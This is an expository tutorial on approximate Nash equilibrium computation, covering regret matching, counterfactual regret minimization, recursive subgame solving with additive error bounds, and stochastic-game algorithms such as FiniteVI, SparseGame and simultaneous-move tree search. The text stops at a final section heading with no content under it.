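# Computing approximate Nash equilibria by solving subgames recursively

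## What does it mean to solve a game approximately, and what does a solver for part of a game return?

In game theory, solving a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. When two players compete and one side's win is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least a certain average result against any opponent. Linear programming finds such strategies for small games, but heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is too large. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues reported in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) that it has just under 10^18 game states. For games this large, researchers settle for approximate equilibria, which they compute by simulating many rounds of play. Often they also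 divide the game into parts and solve the lower parts separately, inside the computation for the upper part. Very small games are enough to show the ideas behind this recursive method.

### Trees, information sets and the value of a game

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree of moves. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, and each leaf lists the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs at every leaf add up to zero, so only player 1's payoff needs to be written down.

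Kroer (2022), in *Extensive-Form Games*, draws a tree with four decisions and six leaves. Each leaf gives player 1's payoff, which player 2 wants to keep low. Player 1 moves first. If player 1 goes left, player 2 chooses between 1 and −1 and takes −1. If player 1 goes right, player 2 can end the game at −2 or pass the move back to player 1, who would then choose 2 from among 1, 2 and −3, so player 2 ends the game at −2. Player 1 does best to go left, and the game is worth −1. This procedure, called backward induction, replaces a whole lower part of the tree with a single number at every step. It handles each position only once, but that is still far too much work for chess, for which Kroer cites an estimate of about 10^45 nodes.

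With hidden information, the players have to mix their actions, as a game with one card shows. Each of two players puts 1 into a pot. Player 1 receives an ace or a king with equal probability, and player 2 does not see the card. Player 1 either folds and loses 1, or bets another 1. After a bet, player 2 either folds and loses 1, or calls, in which case player 1 wins 2 with the ace and loses 2 with the king.

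The two positions after a bet, one for each card, look identical to player 2. They form one information set, meaning the positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, and player 2 must act the same way in both. A strategy assigns a probability to each action at each of a player's information sets. (The standard theory also assumes perfect recall: no player forgets anything they once knew.)

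Player 1 should bet with the ace. If player 1 never bluffs with the king, player 2 can fold to every bet, and player 1 averages 0. If player 1 always bluffs, player 2 can always call, and the average is again 0. Bluffing with the king one time in three earns player 1 an average of 1/3 per game whether player 2 calls or folds. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/3 by calling two bets in three. So 1/3 is the value of the game, the most that player 1 can guarantee and the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. By the minimax theorem, these two amounts are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

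### Scoring an imperfect solution

In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than epsilon by changing only their own strategy. The exploitability of a single strategy is how far its worst-case result falls short of the value of the game. In the card game, never bluffing guarantees player 1 only 0 instead of 1/3, so its exploitability is 1/3. If player 2 always calls, player 1 can bet the aces, fold the kings and earn 1/2, which is 1/6 more than the value, so the exploitability of always calling is 1/6.

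When those two bad strategies play each other, player 1 earns 1/2 and cannot improve on it. Player 2 could gain 1/2 by switching to folding, which would bring player 1 down to 0. The pair is therefore a 1/2-Nash equilibrium, and not an ε-Nash equilibrium for any smaller ε. Its exploitability depends on which definition is used.

*No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) uses a sum, which is 1/2 here whether we add the players' possible gains (0 and 1/2) or their shortfalls (1/3 and 1/6). The two sums are always equal in a zero-sum game. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for learning in games, calls this sum NashConv and defines exploitability as the sum divided by the number of players, which gives 1/4. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*, also take the average, and they point out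 that exploitability epsilon then implies only a 2-epsilon-Nash equilibrium. The card game reaches that limit, since the average is 1/4 and one player can gain 1/2. With n players the factor becomes n, as in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, takes the maximum over the players. This gives 1/2 for the gains and 1/3 for the shortfalls, which Ganzfried uses to describe the two-player zero-sum case.

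The same pair of strategies can have an exploitability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on the convention, so a reader has to check which one each paper uses before comparing figures. Below, the exploitability of a pair means the average.

### Regret and regret matching

Suppose a player faces the same choice round after round. The player's regret for an action is what that action would have earned if played in every round, with the opponent's play unchanged, minus what the player actually earned. Overall regret is the largest of these regrets, and average regret is overall regret divided by the number of rounds. A regret minimizer is a rule for repeated choice whose average regret goes to zero for every possible sequence of payoffs, including those an adversary picks. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Composability of Regret Minimizers*, treat it as a black box that outputs a strategy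 for the next round and then receives the payoffs by which to judge that strategy.

The obvious rule, playing whichever action has the highest regret so far, can fail badly. Farina (2023), in *Learning in Games*, gives a counterexample with two actions whose payoffs are 0 and 1/2 in the first round, 1 and 0 in the second, 0 and 1 in the third, and so on, alternating between the last two pairs. A player who opens with the first action and follows the rule picks the worse action every round and scores nothing, while always playing either action would have scored about half a point per round.

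Hart and Mas-Colell introduced a softer rule, regret matching, in 2000. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, or chooses all actions with equal probability if no regret is positive. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of regret matching on rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The third round below continues that example. All triples are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

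| Round | Player's move | Opponent's move | Regret added | Running total | Next mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | paper | scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the first round rock lost to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The third round ends on the equal mixture, which happens to be the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, but only because this opponent has shown each move once. If the opponent plays rock next, the equal mixture earns 0 on average, the totals move to 3, 4 and 2, and the new mixture leans towards paper. (Game-solving programs often judge the whole mixture by its expected payoff in this way, without drawing a single move from it, and so avoid the noise of the draw.)

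With A actions and a spread of Delta between the highest and lowest payoffs, regret matching has average regret of at most Delta × √(A/T) after T rounds. Farina's proof uses the vector of running regrets with negative entries set to zero. The current mixture is proportional to this vector. The regrets added in each round average to zero under that round's mixture, because the mixture's payoff is the weighted average of the actions' payoffs. The added regrets are therefore at right angles to the vector, so by Pythagoras they increase its squared length by at most their own squared length, which is at most A × Delta². Resetting negative entries to zero can only shorten the vector. After T rounds its length is at most Delta × √(AT). No single regret can exceed that length, and dividing by T gives the bound.

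For rock-paper-scissors, Delta is 2 and A is 3, so 120,000 rounds are enough to keep average regret to at most 0.01 against any opponent. Halving that limit takes four times as many rounds.

### From low regret to an approximate equilibrium

When both players of a zero-sum game keep their regret low, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Let U be the matrix of player 1's payoffs. Let xₜ and yₜ be the players' mixtures in round t, x̄ and ȳ the averages of those mixtures over all T rounds, and p the average payoff that player 1 received. Expected payoff is linear in each player's mixture, so the best fixed strategy against the whole sequence y₁, …, y_T is simply the best reply to ȳ. If both average regrets are at most r, then

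max over x of (x · Uȳ) − p ≤ r

p − min over y of (x̄ · Uy) ≤ r

Add the two lines and p cancels:

max over x of (x · Uȳ) − min over y of (x̄ · Uy) ≤ 2r

The payoff when both players use their average strategies, x̄ · Uȳ, lies between the minimum and the maximum on the left. So neither player can gain more than 2r by deviating, and (x̄, ȳ) is a 2r-Nash equilibrium.

p cancels only because the game is zero-sum, so one player's income is the other's loss. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, writes the result as an identity, in which the gap on the left equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T. The exploitability of the average pair therefore equals the mean of the two average regrets, which is at most r. In the lecture notes *Learning in games* (2024), Farina uses the existence of a regret minimizer to prove the minimax theorem.

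The guarantee covers only the average strategies. Neller and Lanctot warn that the strategies of individual rounds are highly erratic, as the table above shows. After round 1, the mixture contains no rock and loses 1/3 per game on average to an opponent who always plays rock. In a game with several successive decisions, Zinkevich and colleagues weight each round's choice at an information set by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. For example, if a player reaches a decision with probability 1 in one round and calls, and reaches it with probability 0.1 in another and folds, the average strategy calls ten times out of eleven.

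Some methods converge faster than the square-root rate. If both players run optimistic Hedge, their average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of log(mn)/T in a game with m and n actions. Tsuchiya proved in November 2026 that no deterministic method beats the log(mn)/T rate by more than a constant factor when m equals n. Plain regret matching converges no faster than 1/√T in the worst zero-sum games, according to *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025). Practitioners still use methods from the regret matching family. In *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) describe this family as the most effective approach in practice, and they give a variant that reaches the 1/T rate while matching or beating the strongest existing variant on benchmark games.

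The fast rates depend on both players running a suitable algorithm, but the square-root bound holds for any payoffs, which is important when the payoffs come from another solver that makes errors.

### Counterfactual values and CFR

Any extensive-form game can in principle be written as one large matrix, with a row for every complete plan of player 1 and a column for every complete plan of player 2. This is impractical because a player with d decision points and A actions at each has A^d plans, so twenty yes-or-no decisions give more than a million. The alternative is to put a small regret minimizer at each information set, which requires payoffs defined at that set.

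The counterfactual value of an information set is the player's expected payoff there, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to it, assuming the player tries to reach it. In the card game, suppose that player 1 always bets the ace and bets the king half the time. Player 2's information set then contains the ace position with weight 1/2 and the king position with weight 1/4. Calling is worth 1/2 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1/2 to player 2, and folding is worth −3/4, so player 2's regret for not calling grows whenever player 2 folds. If player 1 instead bets the king one time in three, both actions are worth −2/3, so neither adds to player 2's regret.

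Counterfactual value leaves out the player's own probability of reaching a decision so that decisions the player currently avoids can still be evaluated. Suppose a longer game gives player 1 another decision after bluffing with the king, but player 1 currently never bluffs. Ordinary expected value would give that later decision no weight. Its counterfactual value still reflects what good play there would earn, so player 1 can discover that a bluff is worth trying.

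Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced, runs a regret minimizer at every information set. In each round it computes the counterfactual value of every action under the players' current strategies and passes these values to the local minimizers, which return new strategies. At the end it outputs the reach-weighted average of each player's strategies. The method works because a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets. With regret matching at each information set, average regret is therefore at most Delta × N × √(A/T), where N is the number of the player's information sets. Using a variant that samples the cards, Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified poker game of about 1.65 × 10^12 states in less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategies were exploitable within the simplified game by 2.2 thousandths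 of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds.

### The inner solver

CFR in this basic form keeps every information set of the game in memory. The recursive approach replaces the lower part of the tree with a call to an oracle, or inner solver: a subroutine that receives a subgame and returns an approximate equilibrium of it, or only its values. (Game theorists also use "oracle" for a subroutine that finds a best reply to a fixed strategy, as in the "double oracle" method.)

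A solver that returns strategies implicitly returns a value as well. Suppose a pair of strategies is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of a game with value v. Player 1's best reply to player 2's strategy gets at least v, and player 1 is within epsilon of that best reply, so player 1's payoff is at least v − epsilon. The same argument for player 2 shows that this payoff is at most v + epsilon. However, strategies that produce the correct value may not be close to an equilibrium. If both players of rock-paper-scissors always play rock, the payoff is 0, the value of the game, but either player could gain 1 by switching to paper. Values are enough to train the level above, but a program that has to play the subgame also needs strategies for it.

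Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors with the usual payoffs, except that a tie leads into the one-card game. The first stage is a three-by-three matrix whose three diagonal entries are unknown until a solver has solved the card game. An exact solver returns 1/3 for each entry, while a solver with error 0.05 returns a number between about 0.28 and 0.38. In each round, the regret minimizers of the first stage choose their mixtures, the solver fills in the diagonal, and the minimizers use the completed matrix as their payoffs. After enough rounds, the averages of the first-stage mixtures, together with the solver's strategies for the card game, approximately solve the whole game. The exact value of the whole game is 1/9, a third of the diagonal entry, because both players mix equally and the wins and losses cancel. A single number can represent the card game here because both players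 know everything that happened before it, but it is not enough when private information carries over from earlier play.

The inner solver does not have to use a particular method. It may be a linear program, a table of stored answers, or a second pair of regret minimizers with another solver below it, and so on down the tree to the payoffs at the leaves. The level above receives only values, so its regret bound depends on the solver only through the maximum error in those values.

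## How does the recursion work when nothing is hidden, and how do the errors add up?

The recursion is easiest to follow in games where both players always see the whole position and move at the same time, so each player is uncertain only about what the opponent is about to do. Rock-paper-scissors is such a game with a single position. Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2016) also call the longer ones "stacked matrix games" in *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games*. In each position, player 1 picks a row of a matrix and player 2 picks a column. Each entry is either a final payoff or the value of the position that the pair of actions leads to.

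A game with two positions shows the idea. At the start, player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right. Bottom-right gives player 1 a payoff of 1, while top-right and bottom-left give 0. Top-left leads to matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails and player 1 gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be low.

Matching pennies is worth 1/2, since either player can secure that result by choosing heads half the time. With 1/2 in the top-left entry, if player 1 chooses top with probability p, they average p/2 against left and 1 − p against right. These are equal at p = 2/3, so the whole game is worth 1/3. By the same calculation, player 2 should choose left with probability 2/3.

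### The recursion as a program

The procedure below solves any game of this kind. It runs a pair of regret minimizers at each position and calls itself on the subgames one level down to fill in the matrix U of player 1's payoffs.

```
SOLVE(position s)
    if the game ends at s: return the payoff to player 1
    if the table holds s: return the payoff stored with s
    for each pair of actions (i, j):
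        U[i, j] = SOLVE(position that follows s after i and j)
    set all regrets to 0
    repeat T times:
        x = player 1's regret-matching mixture
        y = player 2's regret-matching mixture
        p = x·Uy
        for each i: add (Uy)[i] − p to player 1's regret for i
        for each j: add p − (xU)[j] to player 2's regret for j
    x̄, ȳ = averages of x and of y over the T rounds
    store x̄, ȳ and x̄·Uȳ in the table under s
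    return x̄·Uȳ
```

If chance decides what follows a pair of actions, the entry is the average of the results for the possible next positions, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the call for matching pennies has returned the slightly wrong value 0.52. Both players start the top-level game with equal mixtures, and player 1 averages 0.38. Top would have earned 0.26 and bottom 0.50, so player 1's regrets become −0.12 and 0.12 and the next mixture is all bottom. Player 2's regrets now favor left, so player 2 switches entirely to left. In the second round, player 1 gets 0 where top would have earned 0.52. Player 1's regrets move to 0.40 and 0.12, and the third mixture is about 77% top. The mixtures continue to swing, but their averages settle near the equilibrium of this matrix, where player 1 plays top and player 2 plays left, each with probability 0.658.

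### The additive rule

The regret minimizers and the inner solver are both approximate, and their errors add. Suppose the inner solver returns an η-Nash pair for every position below the top, along with that pair's actual payoff. If (x, y) is an ε-Nash pair for the matrix of those payoffs, the combined strategies are an (ε + η)-Nash pair for the whole game.

To prove it, let Uᵢⱼ be the payoff that the solver's pair earns in the position after actions i and j. When both players follow the combined strategies, player 1 earns x·Uy. Now let player 1 switch to some other plan, with mixture x′ at the top and any play at all below it, while player 2 changes nothing. In the position after i and j, player 2 still plays one half of an η-Nash pair, so player 1 can get at most Uᵢⱼ + η there. Therefore

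payoff after switching ≤ Σ x′ᵢ yⱼ (Uᵢⱼ + η) = x′·Uy + η ≤ x·Uy + ε + η

The last step holds because (x, y) is ε-Nash for U. Player 1 therefore gains at most ε + η by deviating, and the same argument with the signs reversed gives the same bound for player 2.

At the lowest level the entries are final payoffs, which are exact, so the procedure returns ε-Nash pairs. One level up, η equals ε, so the pairs are 2ε-Nash. By induction, after D levels the pair for the whole game is Dε-Nash.

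By induction, the stored strategies are dε-Nash from every position with d levels left, including positions that the two strategies never reach. Game theorists call an equilibrium with this property subgame-perfect. Kroer uses the Cuban missile crisis to show what can happen without it. If the United States does nothing, its payoff is 0 and the Soviet Union's is 2. If it responds, the Soviet Union can compromise, for payoffs of 2 and 1, or start a nuclear war, for a payoff of −1,000 each. It is a Nash equilibrium for the United States to do nothing and the Soviet Union to threaten war, although the Soviet Union would not want to carry out the threat. Backward induction first finds that the Soviet Union would compromise, and then has the United States respond.

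### An inner solver that makes a mistake

In the two-position game, suppose the inner solver has both players choose heads with probability 0.6. They match with probability 0.36 + 0.16, so the solver returns 0.52. Player 1 could raise this to 0.6 by always choosing heads, and player 2 could lower it to 0.4 by always choosing tails. The larger gain is 0.12, so the pair of strategies is 0.12-Nash.

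With 0.52 in the top-level matrix, the exact solution has player 1 choose top with probability 1/1.52, about 0.658, and bottom with probability 0.342. Player 2 chooses left and right with the same probabilities. The combined pair gives player 1 about 0.342, slightly more than the true value of 1/3. Player 2's best deviation is to always choose left and then tails, which holds player 1 to 0.658 × 0.4, about 0.263, and gains about 0.079. Player 1's best deviation, top followed by heads, gains about 0.053. The combined pair is therefore about 0.079-Nash, within the bound of 0.12.

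The two figures differ because player 2 gains 0.12 only when play reaches matching pennies, and player 1 goes there with probability at most 0.658, whatever player 2 chooses. The bound counts in full the largest error among the positions below, as if the deviating player could always steer play there.

The errors can add up to D times ε, where D is the number of decisions in a row and ε is the error allowed at each. Consider a one-player game with four decisions in a row and ε = 0.0125. Continuing at every decision yields 1, while stopping at the first, second, third or fourth decision yields 0.95, 0.9625, 0.975 or 0.9875. A solver working backwards may stop at the fourth decision, since that loses only 0.0125. It may then stop at the third, because 0.975 is within 0.0125 of the 0.9875 that continuing would now yield. Repeating this back to the first decision produces a player who stops immediately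 for 0.95 and loses 0.05, which is four times ε. No general proof can therefore guarantee a loss smaller than D times ε. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisy, 2018) uses a similar chain to show that a standard learning rule that explores at random can lose an amount proportional to the depth.

### Why the solver must report what its own pair earns

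The proof relies on the true payoffs of the returned pairs in one place, where x·Uy must equal what the combined strategies earn because deviations are measured against it. Passing up the exact value of the subgame instead can be worse.

Suppose player 1 chooses between two rooms. In room A, player 1 chooses between payoffs to player 1 of 0.5 and 0.4. In room B, player 2 chooses whether player 1 gets 0.49 or 0.59. An approximate inner solver picks 0.4 in room A and 0.59 in room B, and both solutions are 0.1-Nash. If it returns the payoffs from these choices, the top-level solver compares 0.4 with 0.59 and picks room B. Player 1 then can't gain by deviating and player 2 could gain 0.1, so the combined strategy is 0.1-Nash, as the rule guarantees. If the inner solver instead returns the exact values of the rooms, the top-level solver compares 0.5 with 0.49 and picks room A. Player 1 gets 0.4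 there but could get 0.59 by switching to room B, so the combined strategy is only 0.19-Nash.

If each reported number is within δ of the pair's real payoff, the guarantee weakens to ε + η + 2δ, because the deviation can look worse than it is by up to δ and the recommended play can look better than it is by up to δ. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) uses the same fact when it rounds a game's payoffs, since changing every payoff by at most ε worsens an approximate equilibrium by at most 2ε. A solver that reports exact values guarantees only ε + 3η, because the exact value can differ from the payoff of an η-Nash pair by as much as η.

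That claim is about the worst case. In the two-position game, passing up the exact 1/2 instead of 0.52 would have given a slightly better pair, about 0.076-Nash. Reporting the pair's own payoff still makes sense, because the program can compute it with one multiplication and the additive rule then holds unconditionally.

Errors in the entries are less of a problem if a program needs only the value of the game. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) proves that the value of a matrix game changes by no more than the largest change in any entry. An error of δ at one level therefore causes an error of at most δ in the values one level up.

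The rule also assumes that each level finishes before the one above it starts. When all levels learn at once from averages of the rewards so far, Kovařík and Lisý prove only a bound that grows with the square of the depth.

### What it costs to store positions, and what it costs to recompute them

Because errors add across levels, an error target for the whole game can be split into a target for each position. In a game with 4 levels, 3 actions per player in every position and payoffs between 0 and 1, each level may contribute 0.0125 if the total error must stay within 0.05. After T rounds of regret matching with A actions per player, each player's average regret is at most √(A/T), and the pair's error is at most twice that. A position therefore needs at most 4A/ε² rounds to reach an error of ε, which here is 12/0.0125², or 76,800.

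A game with nine pairs of actions in every position has 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820 positions across four levels. Solving each once takes about 63 million rounds, each with a few dozen additions and multiplications. At a billion rounds per second, the program finishes in less than a tenth of a second.

If the program instead stores nothing and reruns the inner solver in every round of the level above, the numbers of rounds at each level multiply. Even if each round makes just one call to the level below, the lowest level runs 76,800⁴ rounds, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, which would take roughly 1,100 years at the same speed. If each round refills all nine entries, the lowest level runs 729 times as many rounds. Halving the permitted error multiplies the work by 4 if the program stores its results and by 4⁴ = 256 if it doesn't.

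The program can fill in the matrix once, before the first round, and store it because the entries do not depend on what happens above them. Matching pennies remains the same game with the same solution whatever mixtures the players use at the top. With hidden information, the subgame changes whenever the mixtures above it change, so the program cannot solve it just once in advance.

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, which also helps. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, test their methods on Alesia, a betting game with a token on a row of five boxes. Each turn, both players bet coins from a fixed budget, and the token moves one box towards the higher bidder's goal. Suppose player 1 bets 3 and then 2, while player 2 bets 1 and then 4. The token moves one box and then back, and each player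 has spent 5 coins. If player 1 instead bets 2 and then 3, and player 2 bets 4 and then 1, they reach the same position. With 20 coins each, the game has at most 5 × 21 × 21 = 2,205 positions before it ends, far fewer than the possible histories of bets.

For this reason, the usual running-time estimate for the stored version counts positions rather than histories. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) notes that solving a two-player zero-sum game with a fixed number of steps takes time polynomial in the number of steps times the number of positions, with one linear program per position. Linear programming solves small matrices exactly, so ε is practically zero and errors do not build up. Regret minimizers are more useful when the matrices are large or their entries are noisy or still changing.

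A program can also avoid solving some of the positions. Bošanský and colleagues first treat the players as if they moved in turn. If player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move, the game's value is at most the true value, and if player 2 moves first, it is at least the true value. In one of their examples, player 1's payoffs are 2 and 0 in one row and 3 and 4 in the other. Both orders of play give 3, so the value is 3 and nobody has to mix. In matching pennies the two orders give 0 and 1, so the program has to solve the matrix. The bounds are quick to compute, because games in which the players take turns need no mixing. They combine the bounds with the double-oracle method, which starts from a few actions for each player and adds best replies until neither player can improve, so the program never evaluates many of the entries. In some games this took less than 2% of the time of plain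 backward induction.

Sometimes a program has to solve a game nearly the same as one it has already solved, for instance because its estimates of the payoffs at the bottom have improved. It can then start from the old regrets, scaled down, instead of from zero. Becker and Sunberg tested this on a pursuit game five moves deep, in which one car tries to reach a goal and another tries to intercept it. Both solvers had 64 rounds in the true game, but one started from regrets and strategies learned in a slightly different game. Over 32 trials, the average sum of the two players' possible gains was 0.150 for that solver and 0.251 for the one that started from zero. Copying the regrets and strategies still helped when they contained errors of up to 0.1, but by 0.2 it gave worse results than starting from zero.

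### FiniteVI: the recursion with payoffs at every step

In a stochastic game, the players receive a payoff at every step, and the next position, or state, is random, with probabilities that depend on both players' actions. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2000) gives two algorithms for stochastic games with a fixed number of steps. Both also work for general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

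The first algorithm, FiniteVI, stores everything. For each state s and each number t of steps remaining, it builds two matrices, one for each player. An entry is the immediate payoff for a pair of actions plus the expected payoff from the next state with t − 1 steps remaining:

Qₖ[s, t](i, j) = Mₖ[s](i, j) + Σ P(s′ | s, i, j) × vₖ[s′, t − 1]

Mₖ[s] holds player k's immediate payoffs in state s, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and vₖ is what player k earns from s′ onward under the strategies already computed. The running time grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the number of states, because the sum for each state runs over all next states.

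To get strategies from the matrices, the algorithm needs a Nash selection function, a fixed rule that takes a pair of matrices and returns one of their Nash equilibria. In a zero-sum game the choice of rule hardly matters, since all equilibria of a matrix have the same value. In a general-sum game, different equilibria can have very different payoffs. In "Bach or Stravinsky", two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if both choose Bach, 1 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 each if they choose differently. Both choosing Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Stravinsky. The selection function returns one equilibrium, and the level above receives its payoffs.

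Given this choice, the induction works as in the zero-sum case. Kearns and colleagues fix player 2's strategy and ask whether player 1 can gain by deviating. By the induction hypothesis, player 1 cannot gain after the first step. Player 1 cannot gain at the first step either, because the matrices contain the true payoffs from the play that follows, and the players use an equilibrium of those matrices. This argument does not depend on how the two players' payoffs are related. The proof of the additive rule above does not assume a zero-sum game either, so the rule also holds for general-sum games as long as the solver reports each player's own payoff.

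Outside zero-sum games, there is no known efficient way to solve the individual matrices in general. Low regret for both players no longer implies a Nash equilibrium. *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026) cites the standard result that computing an ε-Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but are thought to be hard to solve. The recursion still lets us solve one matrix at a time. If every position has only a few actions, each equilibrium is easy to find by trying all combinations of actions that the players might use.

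The induction can also fail when players coordinate through a mediator. In an example from *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026), player 1 chooses between a certain payoff of 5/4 and going on to Bach or Stravinsky, where a mediator tosses a coin and tells both players which concert to attend. Going on is worth 3/2 to player 1 on average, so backward induction recommends it. But if the mediator gives each player the complete plan before the first choice, a player 1 who is told "Stravinsky" expects only 1 from going on and does better to take the 5/4. Anagnostides and colleagues repair the method by choosing, at each position, a correlated equilibrium in which each player expects the same payoff whatever the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium has this property, so FiniteVI is not affected.

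### SparseGame: sampling instead of storing

FiniteVI has to visit every state, which is impossible when there are too many of them or infinitely many. SparseGame, the second algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, needs only a simulator that can draw a random next state for any state and pair of actions. To choose a move in state s with H steps remaining, it works as follows:

1. For each pair of actions, it draws m next states from the simulator.
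2. It calls itself on each of these states with H − 1 steps remaining, and receives estimated payoffs for both players.
3. It averages the m estimates, adds the immediate payoffs and enters the results in two matrices.
4. It applies the Nash selection function to the matrices, and returns the equilibrium and its estimated payoffs.

The players run this computation again in every state they actually reach. Its running time does not depend on the number of states, but it is exponential in the number of steps. Kearns and colleagues give the size of the call tree as m^H. Counting the A² pairs of actions separately gives (A²m)^H.

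Their Theorem 2 states how large the sample has to be. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and

m > c × ((H³/ε²) log(H/ε) + H log(A/ε))

for some constant c, then following SparseGame at every step is a 2Hε-Nash pair for the game with H steps. This is the additive rule again, with a contribution of 2ε per step. The selection function solves each matrix exactly, so there is no error from that source. However, the entries are estimates from samples and differ from the true payoffs by up to ε in expectation. As in the general case above, the players pay for this error twice, since it can flatter the recommended actions and also hide a better one.

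The theorem shows that the sample size need not grow with the number of states, but using its guarantee directly would take far too much computation. For 4 steps and a total error of 0.05, ε must be 0.00625. Even with c set to 1, m is then about 10.6 million, and m⁴ is about 10²⁸. FiniteVI, which uses a table, would take much less computation for any game whose states fit in memory.

Both players also have to use the same copy of the algorithm, with the same random samples. Suppose a selection function picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the two concerts in Bach or Stravinsky have almost equal totals. A small difference between samples can then change which one it picks. If player 1's copy selects Bach and player 2's copy selects Stravinsky, both get 0. With a common copy, they get the same estimates and make the same choice. Kearns and colleagues point out that the result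 is, strictly speaking, a correlated equilibrium, since the players share a source of randomness.

The danger is much smaller in zero-sum games, where combining one player's strategy from one exact equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium. Combining strategies from two ε-Nash pairs in the same way gives a 4ε-Nash pair at worst.

### Games without a last step

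The induction starts from the last step, so it does not directly cover games that go on forever. In such games, players usually discount the future by multiplying the payoff after k steps by γᵏ, for some γ below 1. Errors at later stages are discounted in the same way. For M stages with an error of ξ at each, *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (2023) gives a total error of ξ × (1 + γ + … + γ^(M−1)). With γ = 0.9, this never exceeds 10ξ for any number of stages.

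That figure assumes the players keep a separate mixture for every stage. In an endless game it is more natural to compute a single mixture for each state and use it at every visit, but this increases the effect of the errors. For zero-sum games, Perolat and colleagues prove a bound of (2γε + ε′)/(1 − γ)², where ε is the error in estimating values and ε′ the error in solving the matrices. With γ = 0.9 this comes to 180ε + 100ε′. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the errors first accumulate in the estimated values, and the players then act on those estimates at every step.

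Shapley proved in 1953 that repeating the backward step converges to an equilibrium in discounted zero-sum games, but Kearns and colleagues found a general-sum game in which it does not. However long the algorithm runs, and whichever Nash selection function it uses, it keeps returning to strategies that are not even an approximate equilibrium. The proof for FiniteVI does not carry over to the infinite-horizon version because each matrix is computed as if the players will continue with the strategies from the previous rounds of the computation. They actually repeat the latest strategy forever, so the matrix entries are not their true payoffs.

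## Can the regret minimizers at all levels learn at the same time?

The recursive procedure has to solve the lower part of a game before the players at the top can compare their first two actions. With five levels and nine pairs of actions in every position, a program solves 7,380 positions before it returns to the first one. In a larger game, a program with a minute to choose its move may run out of time before that.

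The alternative, simultaneous-move Monte Carlo tree search (SM-MCTS), puts a pair of regret minimizers at every position and lets them all learn together from games the program plays against itself. Each simulated game visits only one position per level, and the program can stop at any time and use the average strategies it has so far. Programs used SM-MCTS for the computer game Tron and the card game Urban Rivals before anyone had proved that it finds an equilibrium.

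### One pass of the search

The program keeps a tree of the positions it has visited, which at first holds only the current one. A single pass looks like this, with payoffs between 0 and 1:

```
PASS(position s)
    if the game ends at s: return the payoff to player 1
    if s is not in the tree:
        add s to the tree
        play random moves from s to the end of the game
        return the payoff to player 1
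    draw action i from player 1's mixture at s
    draw action j from player 2's mixture at s
    u = PASS(position that follows s after i and j)
    update player 1's regrets at s: action i paid u
    update player 2's regrets at s: action j paid 1 − u
    return u
```

SOLVE, the recursive procedure, fills in a whole matrix before its first round. PASS follows one path and returns one number, so each player learns the payoff of the chosen action but not of the others. Regret matching can still work with an estimate. If a player takes an action that had probability 0.2 and receives 0.6, the program subtracts 0.6 from the regret of every action and then adds 0.6/0.2 = 3 to the regret of the action taken. Averaged over the random choice of action, each regret changes by the correct amount. Dividing by a small probability would make this correction huge, so the player chooses an action uniformly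 at random in a fraction γ of the rounds.

Exp3, the other rule that Kovařík and Lisý study, corrects for the draw in the same way. It estimates the total payoff of each action and chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with these estimates. UCB, the most popular rule in tree search, is unsuitable here because it can fail to reach an equilibrium even in a game with a single simultaneous move.

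### Low regret everywhere and a bad strategy

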